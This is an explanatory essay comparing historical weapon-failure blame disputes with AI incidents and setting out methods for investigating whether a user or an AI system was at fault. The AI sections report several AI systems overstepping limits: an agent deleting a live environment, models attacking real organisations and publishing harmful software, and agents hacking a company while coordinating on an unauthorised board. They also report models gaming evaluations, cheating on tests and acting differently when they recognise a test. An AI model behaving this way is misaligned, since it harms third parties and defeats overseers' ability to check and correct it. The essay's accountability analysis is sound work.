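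Even the most celebrated German submarine attack of the war nearly failed because of these torpedoes. In October 1939 Günther Prien took U-47 into the British naval base at Scapa Flow and found the battleship *Royal Oak* at anchor. Wright (2010), in *Wolves Without Teeth*, describes how one torpedo stuck in its tube, one hit the bow so weakly that most of the British crew went back to sleep, and three disappeared. Prien reloaded, fired three more and sank the ship. He recorded the failures in his log, but they did not feature in the celebrations when he got home.

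Wright concludes that the missing torpedoes were duds, because a torpedo that missed should have exploded against the rocky shore. Two of them also veered sharply off course, possibly because of a steering fault or a mistake in the crew's preparation. He notes that the writer Heinz Trompelt attributes the German torpedo crisis more to human shortcomings than to design. But Prien was attacking an anchored ship and did not have to estimate its speed or course, so poor aim is not a good explanation for the failures in this attack.

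As complaints accumulated, officials in the Torpedo Directorate questioned whether captains were correctly estimating the figures used to set the magnetic detonator, according to the journalist Thomas Sanger. The question was reasonable, because the right setting depended on the target's size and the earth's magnetic field. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, kept complaining on his captains' behalf. In October 1939, the second month of the war, he told them to use only the contact setting. When the Directorate announced that it had corrected the magnetic detonator, Dönitz allowed it again, but misfires increased almost immediately and he reinstated the ban. Sanger writes that this cycle continued for some time.

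When Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, U-boats repeatedly fired at British warships with almost no success. The German navy held an inquiry. Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Glorious sinking…* reports that the navy's torpedo experts had test-fired the contact detonator only twice, in 1928, before fitting it to every torpedo. They had tested the magnetic detonator almost as poorly. According to Military Analysis, the navy court-martialled several senior officials of the Directorate for negligence.

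Even so, the repairs took years. Wright says the navy had removed the most serious defects by early 1942, almost two years after Norway, and the last of them only in early 1943, when it introduced new magnetic detonators. The depth fault was hard to find because it depended on the air pressure inside the U-boat. The pressure rose during a long dive, and some of the air leaked into the chamber that held the torpedo's depth control. The control compared the water pressure outside with the air pressure in the chamber, so the extra air made the torpedo run too deep. A torpedo fired after a short dive on a test range would not have shown the fault.

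Because Dönitz believed his crews, he stopped using the torpedoes' magnetic setting within two months, while the American Pacific Fleet took 18 months. But he could not redesign a torpedo, and the officials who could doubted the captains until the Norwegian campaign. The German navy then accepted that its torpedoes were defective, but it still needed almost two years to find and repair the depth fault.

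### Comparing the dates

The next table compares the main dates for the American torpedo, the rifle and the welded ships.

| Fault | First complaints | Operators blamed | Decisive test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 running depth | December 1941 to January 1942 | Late January 1942 | June 1942 | August 1942, when crews began correcting for it |
| Mark 14 firing pin | Early in the war | Early 1942 onwards | August 1943 | September to October 1943 |
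| M16 rate of fire | By October 1966 | Late 1966 | Late 1965 | December 1966 |
| Welded hulls | January 1943 | April 1943 | Laboratory advice by May 1943 | Design changes by May 1943 |

Only in the torpedo case did complaints come first, then blame, then a test and a repair, which is the order to expect if blame delays repairs. With the M16, Army engineers had measured the effect of ball powder about a year before headquarters in Vietnam asked for help. The Army then took until December 1966 to put Colt's heavier buffer into production, but the team that blamed poor cleaning reached Vietnam only late that year, too late to have caused most of the delay.

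The ships are the strongest counterexample to the claim that blame delays repairs. Design changes came into force within about four months of the *Schenectady* breaking in two, even though the FBI arrested the Baltimore welders during those months. The FBI pursued the welders while engineers studied the hulls, and neither had to wait for the other. At the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, by contrast, the same office judged the captains' complaints and decided what to test, so its doubts about the captains could prevent a test. Blame is probably most likely to delay a repair when one organisation does both jobs.

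### How much of the delay was due to blame

About 22 months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first patrol with repaired firing pins in its Mark 14 torpedoes. The Bureau's team blamed the crews in late January 1942, and Lockwood fired through his net on 20 June. His test needed only a net and three torpedoes, so the Bureau could have run it in February. By this rough estimate, blaming the crews caused nearly five months of that delay, or just over a fifth.

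Blame may have caused more delay than that. Another ten months passed between August 1942, when premature explosions became noticeable, and June 1943, when Nimitz had the magnetic feature switched off. The Bureau doubted the captains' reports for part of that time, but it was also working on the problem. Before the end of 1942 it told Newport to redesign the exploder with batteries instead of a generator, according to Rowland and Boyd's chapter on ibiblio. It also proposed that the exploder arm itself after 700 yards instead of 450, but the Pacific commanders rejected the change. If blame caused half of those ten months, it would account for a little under half of the total delay.

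In Germany, officials doubted the captains for at most a quarter of the time between the start of the war and the removal of the worst defects (seven of roughly 28 months).

Overconfidence would probably have delayed the American tests even if nobody had accused the crews. Rowland and Boyd attribute the Bureau's reluctance to "misplaced confidence in its own past work". In January 1942 the Bureau readily told the fleet that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet too deep, but it was much slower to doubt its newest one. Officials may have blamed the captains partly because they were sure of the torpedo and needed another explanation for the misses.

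The magnetic feature masked the firing pin's fault for most of the time that the pin went unrepaired. Once the Navy switched that feature off, it needed only about three months to find the fault and send out a submarine with the new pins.

Secrecy and scarcity mattered more before the war, when they kept both navies from discovering defects. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from making torpedoes, so its engineers developed their electric torpedo secretly and partly in Sweden. The torpedo's battery was heavy and wore out, so crews trained with the navy's other type before going to war with the electric one.

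Missing knowledge was the biggest obstacle to fully repairing the ships. Engineers could round a hatch corner in 1943, but they did not yet know how to write a specification that would reliably exclude brittle steel, and clearing the Baltimore welders of blame would not have helped them write one.

The American torpedo dispute also left submariners with a distrust of magnetic exploders that outlasted the repairs. The Bureau had modified versions ready by the autumn of 1943, but submariners were suspicious of them too, and no submarine tried them in service after April 1944. According to NavWeaps, the distrust lasted as long as thirty years after the war.

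## AI failures attributed to users and operators

When an AI system fails, the company that built it may also employ the user, hold the logs and write the first public explanation. The Bureau of Ordnance was in a similar position with the Mark 14 torpedo, and a software company has much the same reasons to blame a user's mistake rather than a fault in its product. But some AI failures begin with a user's mistake, and after one of the worst incidents of 2026, many people blamed AI before there was much evidence about the cause.

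### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and its own engineers use. It can change software and computer systems as well as suggest changes. In mid-December 2025, one system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times later reported that Kiro was responsible. Its report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

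Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises the newspaper's account. Kiro caused the outage by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Those permissions were too broad by mistake, so apparently nobody else had to approve the deletion.

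Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, meaning a set of permissions, had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

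Amazon is right that the permissions mattered. Correcting access controls limits the damage that both careless engineers and faulty agents can do. If Amazon had blamed only Kiro, it might have replaced the agent and left the permissions as they were.

But this does not show that Kiro worked properly. The broad permissions made the deletion possible, but something still had to carry it out. The claim that the same thing could happen with any tool also leaves out how often it would. Suppose that engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete something in one change out of 10,000, and that an agent does so in one out of 1,000. Over the same number of changes, the agent will cause ten times as many wrongful deletions. Amazon's statement gives no such rates.

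An investigator could apply the substitution test to Kiro by asking whether another engineer with the same task and permissions would have deleted the environment. Kiro did nothing unusual if most engineers would have, but its action was a cause of the outage in its own right if hardly any would have. Amazon did not describe the task, the engineer's instructions or any warning the engineer saw in its statement, so outsiders cannot tell which is true.

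It is also unclear which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role or known how much the agent could do. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. That precaution is sensible, but it suggests that a latent condition in the company's procedures contributed to the failure, along with one person's mistake.

The newspaper also reported a second incident. According to a repost of the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon first said that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. The two replies may be consistent, if the second incident happened in some internal system, but readers still can't tell what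 happened. Amazon also reportedly deleted a reference to AI from an internal document. It may have been removing an awkward fact or correcting a mistaken draft, and readers can't tell which from the deletion alone.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to defend it, and the unnamed employees may have had their own reasons to criticise it. The outage probably required both a human mistake over permissions and an action by the agent.

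### Anthropic's second look at its own models

A few months later, a similar configuration mistake at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, led to more serious harm. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability on practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left a connection open.

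At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed and that it was arguably reasonable for them to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise. But it criticised one model, Claude Mythos 5, for how far it went.

In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident. The company still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, but it now also found fault with the models' behaviour. The models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

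Mythos 5 worried the company most. It had published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system. The model therefore had evidence that the system was real, and the false instruction does not fully excuse what it did.

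The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, which the July report had presented as encouraging. But it carried on in most reruns, so its original good behaviour may have been luck.

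Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. A model's account of its actions can be wrong, as a pilot's can, so investigators need to check both against what happened.

Amazon and Anthropic each found that someone had set up access wrongly, and each could truthfully say that correct settings would have prevented the harm. Anthropic also asked whether its models had behaved acceptably given the wrong settings. That question matters because a properly sealed environment can hide a fault in the model. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access. Repairing the first environment would not have prevented those actions.

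Anthropic was investigating itself, however, and a company can be wrong even when it criticises its own product. It could not find a single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but Anthropic was unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour. The models in the incidents had also been running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to conduct its own investigation, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

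### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury had to quantify how much a driver and the manufacturer, Tesla, had each contributed to a crash. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

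McGee settled with the victims before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. It argued that McGee was solely to blame because he was speeding, was not looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. This is a strong argument, because McGee knew he was driving and chose to look for his phone, and most drivers would presumably have slowed down first.

The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports their two main theories as being that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, and that its system for checking drivers' attention was inadequate. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" gave a misleading impression of what the system could do.

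In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to the driver, McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says jurors decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make him inattentive.

The jury ordered Tesla to pay far more than its share of the victims' losses. Jurors valued those losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33 per cent share was $42.6 million, but they added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The result also depended on Benavides and Angulo being bystanders. If McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School. Most drivers who crash while using such a system are in his position, so a manufacturer may pay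 nothing for a design that a jury considers one-third responsible.

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It said the verdict was contrary to Florida law, due process and common sense, and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla said it would appeal.

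Bloom's ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence, not that 33 per cent is the correct figure or that another jury would have chosen it. The shares measure responsibility, not physical cause. If McGee had been watching the road, the crash would almost certainly not have happened. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have kept his eyes up, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The verdict depends partly on how likely the jurors thought he was to keep his eyes up without Autopilot.

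### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been monitoring an automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped make such mistakes likely.

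Operators can end up blamed for AI failures without anyone planning it. As James Reason noticed, automation leaves operators mostly monitoring, yet they are still on duty when it fails. They also get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over.

The term is often easy to misapply, because it covers only people who had little real control. McGee is a poor example because he could have stopped the car at any time before he looked away. The engineer who used Kiro might be a better one. If Kiro deleted the environment without showing its plan, the engineer had almost no chance to prevent it. But if Kiro showed the plan and the engineer approved it without reading it, the engineer had a good deal of control and did not use it. The published accounts don't show which happened.

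### Experiments on who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether people tend to blame the human or the machine for an accident. They described invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it, and asked who was at fault. One of the two was driving, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake.

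When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that had made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore fail to hold manufacturers to a high enough standard, and that national safety rules might be needed. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay nearly $250 million, so the case only partly fits their warning. The jurors had also heard far more evidence than someone reading a short description.

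Two later studies address Elish's concern more directly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers, Gray and Bigman, 2024) found that having the option to take over made people blame the human more, even when the human had no time to use it. A company that adds an override button may therefore shift blame to its users without giving them any useful control.

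Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did. This need not contradict Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed the machine less when both had made mistakes. People may judge a machine severely when it is clearly the sole cause and more leniently when they can also find a human error, as somebody nearly always can in the disputes this section covers.

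In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in an invented case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist had overruled it than if the AI had missed it too. They judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI was wrong. Without that information, people can easily fall into a form of hindsight bias, forgetting that a doctor who follows every alarm will also act on many false ones.

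These experiments measure how people assign blame once they have been told what happened, whereas an investigator usually has to work out who made a mistake. The results also come mostly from members of the public, who may judge differently from engineers, accident boards or judges. The findings are a reason to be wary of quick verdicts against users, but they cannot show that any particular verdict was wrong.

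### The school strike in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. The United States was using an AI-assisted system called Maven to help select targets, and the first popular explanation for the strike was a fault in the AI.

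Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Palantir's Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Anthropic's Claude was one component. Reports differ on how much Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest.

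President Trump first said Iran was responsible. Within two weeks, a preliminary American inquiry found that the United States had hit the school. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further and called the early speculation about AI wrong.

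Later reporting supported part of this. The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, and the American target database still listed it as military. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, using seven-year-old images, without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

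These are latent conditions, and most of them existed long before the military used AI to pick targets in Iran. The analyst in 2019 did the job properly, so blaming "human error" in general would be unfair to that analyst. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the institution is responsible. She cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike on misidentified people that killed ten civilians. Those strikes show that the military can make terrible targeting mistakes without Maven, but Maven may still have contributed to this one. Blaming AI could also create a moral crumple zone in reverse, where the machine is blamed for the failures of the people who ran the system.

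Commanders may also have known that the data were poor. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings about outdated target intelligence before the strike but bypassed them for "expediency", according to Common Dreams. If that is true, people with the authority to wait chose not to, which is harder to excuse than a missed note.

In October, however, the explanation moved partly back towards AI. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives further details from Bloomberg's sources. Military records mislabelled the school, and Maven then recommended it as a target. Some staff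 at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and the civilian-harm team, which had lost staff, did not assess the site.

Both early explanations were too simple. The wrong label was already in the database, so the error apparently did not originate with AI. But a faster system can pass a wrong label to more people and leave them less time to question it. For example, if 20 teams shared 1,000 targets over a 12-hour day, each target would get about 14 minutes. Checking whether a building had changed since an old photograph could easily take longer.

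Attributing a failure to "overreliance on AI" also blames users, so the reliance itself needs explaining. If Maven clearly showed that the image was seven years old and an officer approved the target anyway, the officer made a serious error. If Maven presented the site as a current military target, with no date or warning, most officers with the same training would probably have trusted it, and the fault would lie more with the system's design. The published accounts do not say what the staff saw on their screens.

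The most recent official finding came in September, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. The American investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the American report until after the November elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date, and it was still unclear whether anyone had ordered the optional check of the intelligence behind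 the target.

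## How to test whether the user or the AI system failed

The public accounts of the Kiro outage and the Minab strike do not make clear how much of either failure was the user's fault. An investigator who has an AI agent's records can often find out more by giving the agent the same task many times, changing one thing at a time, and seeing which changes make the failure more or less common.

### Preserving the records

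The investigator first has to stop anyone from changing or deleting the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include what the user typed, what the agent did in response and any reasoning it wrote down.

The investigator also needs the exact version of the model and its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. In May 2025, somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator could not have found the cause from a log that recorded only the model's name.

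Agents also depend on ordinary software, often called scaffolding or a harness, to pass instructions and results between the model and its tools. If this software cuts off an error message, the agent may carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has warned that testing only the model can miss the harness's effect.

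A company that has just had its data deleted will probably tighten permissions the same day. That is sensible, but somebody should copy the old settings first, because they are easy to lose.

### Rerunning the task

Next, the investigator builds a copy of the system with the same permissions and realistic but disposable data. Somebody has to check that the copy is cut off from live systems, which Anthropic failed to do in its hacking tests. The investigator can also simulate the tools. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and simulates the results of the model's commands. An agent in such a test can issue a delete command and get a plausible reply without deleting anything.

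The investigator should first rerun the task exactly as it was, using the user's original words. If the failure never recurs, it may be rare, or the reruns may have lacked something that mattered. Even 200 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent.

Then the investigator changes the user, the model version and the permissions, one at a time, and compares how often the task fails. To change the user, the investigator runs the substitution test with real substitutes, who write their own instructions for the agent.

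### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's live customer data while clearing out old files. The engineer who ran the agent had permission to delete anything, and the company had switched to a new version of the model a week earlier. The agent's maker blames the engineer, saying the instructions were careless.

Ten other engineers each run the task 20 times in a safe copy. The agent deletes the live data in 14 of the 200 runs, or 7 per cent. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

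1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.035

so the true rate is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 per cent. The real uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because the formula treats every run as independent and one engineer's 20 runs are likely to resemble each other.

Of the ten engineers, two see 0 deletions, four see 1, two see 2 and two see 3. If all ten had the same 7 per cent risk on every run, each would have a 23 per cent chance (0.93²⁰) of seeing none in 20 runs. On average, about 7.7 of the ten would see at least one deletion, and one or two would see three or more. The actual counts are eight and two.

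These results give no sign that the failure depends on who is using the agent. But 20 runs each is too few to prove that all ten engineers were equally careful. An engineer twice as likely as the others to cause a deletion would still have about a 70 per cent chance of causing three or fewer.

The original engineer may also have been unusual. If his exact words led to a deletion in about 7 per cent of reruns, his instructions were no worse than anyone else's. If they did so in 60 per cent, the maker would be right that his instructions were bad, but it would still have to explain the 7 per cent rate for everyone else.

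With the previous version of the model, the same ten engineers get one deletion in 200 runs. If the two versions were equally risky, the chance that at least 14 of the 15 deletions came from the new one would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the update almost certainly made deletions more likely. The size of the increase is less certain, because one deletion in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3 per cent.

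Finally, the engineers run the new version 200 times with restricted permissions and get no deletions. This shows that better access controls would have protected the data. But if the restrictions made deletion impossible, the result is little evidence of the agent's judgement, so the investigators should also count the runs in which the agent tried to delete data. If it tried in about 14 runs and the system stopped it each time, the agent is as faulty as before.

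If the rates are accurate, keeping the old version would have prevented about 93 per cent of the deletions, and restricting permissions would have prevented all of them. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the deletions required both the new version and the broad permissions. The maker's claim that the customer's settings allowed the damage and the customer's claim that the update made it far more common would therefore both be true.

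Testing one change at a time can also miss a bad combination, as it could have with the M16's powder and buffer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Testing changes to an agent in combination takes more runs but no new equipment.

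### Users who ignore warnings

Makers fairly object that some users ignore clear warnings, and the same tests can support that objection. Suppose that before each deletion the agent had paused, named the live database and asked for approval, and that nine engineers had refused every time while the tenth approved all 14 deletions. Nine people with the same training, model and permissions as the tenth would then have read the message and avoided the harm, so it would be reasonable to hold the tenth engineer mainly responsible.

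The investigator would also need to know how often the agent asked for approval in ordinary work. If it asked 60 times a day, nearly always about harmless changes, users would soon start approving requests without reading them. The control room at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with its alarms. Investigators can test this by giving some engineers a full day's work before the dangerous request appears, and by varying the wording of the warning. If a specific warning prevented nearly all the deletions and the maker had used a vague one, the maker should have written a better warning.

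Makers can foresee some misuse. If 40 customers had already approved the same deletion by mistake, the maker could have expected another to do so. The best evidence of what the maker knew is the complaints it had received, its test results and its internal messages. Investigators need to use only evidence that existed before the accident, because hindsight bias can be as unfair to a software designer as to a pilot. A maker has a stronger defence if a user deliberately switched off a safeguard or falsely told the agent that a manager had approved the change.

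### Why AI is easier to test than a torpedo

Investigators can often repeat an AI task for very little money, whereas a torpedo was expensive and usually sank. In February 2026 the research group Transluce looked into why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a set of complex computing tasks.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) explains how the group reran the tasks and compared one model's failures with the other's successes on the same task. Its analysis software found a probable cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of its runs, compared with 29 per cent for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. Those tasks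 may not have been representative, so this doesn't prove that the newer model was better overall. But someone who looked only at the scores would probably have blamed the model for a problem that came largely from the test.

Investigators may also have a nearly complete record of what happened, whereas a submarine captain had only a periscope and the sound of his torpedo's propellers. The agent's written reasoning can be especially revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping some of the tests. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide them, so the commands an agent ran are more reliable evidence than its reasoning.

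### Why AI is sometimes harder to test

An AI model can respond differently to the same request, as one of Anthropic's did when investigators reran its attack. In Transluce's rerun of Terminal-Bench, the gap between the two models was 11.4 points instead of 6.5. A single rerun therefore proves very little. In the invented example, a maker who ran the task once would have a 93% chance of seeing no deletion, and could then honestly report that it could not reproduce the fault.

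Unlike a stored torpedo, an AI system may also have changed since the accident. Many customers use a model over the internet, so its maker can update it without them installing anything. An engineer who reruns a task a month later may be testing different software under the same name. Customers need a record of the exact version they used, and makers need to keep old versions available for testing.

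Outsiders often have no logs. Transluce publishes reports of apparent AI agents that people notice on the public internet, and one report in October 2026 described what may have been an agent searching five archives for historical newspapers. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the agent's model and operator as unknown. Without a record of who instructed the agent, nobody can tell whether it was following its instructions.

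A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw it reason extensively about the test environment. The model also exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. With cheating counted as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 11 hours. With cheating counted as success, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. METR trusted neither figure and thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheated. An investigator who slightly rewrites a task for a rerun might therefore change the failure rate.

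Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour. More realistic tests should help, and OpenAI says models are less likely to recognise its simulations as simulations. Investigators can also compare the agent's behaviour in the safe copy with the logs of its real work. If it deletes data in 7 per cent of real tasks but never in the copy, the copy is probably flawed.

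Some failures appear only during long use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This was much better than waiting for customers to find the failures, but because the earlier tests had missed them, passing those tests would have been weak evidence that a customer was at fault.

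### Who can investigate

A customer can do much of this testing if it has kept its logs and the maker still offers the old version. The customer normally can't see how the maker trained the model, what the maker's monitors recorded or what other customers have complained about. An investigator needs the maker's cooperation or a court order to get that information.

Outsiders have investigated one serious incident from inside a company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says it notes any redactions by OpenAI that mattered to its conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for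 deceptive behaviour, later argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also says evaluators should own no shares in the company. EconoTimes reports that METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

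These redactions can be extensive. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. The paper still gave METR's main conclusions and described what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning. In a dispute over a faulty update, the maker might want to keep the details of that update secret.

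OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access in its six-week project is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

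Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which say OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal in an investigation of blame, because an employee's memory might be the only evidence that somebody warned about a fault before release.

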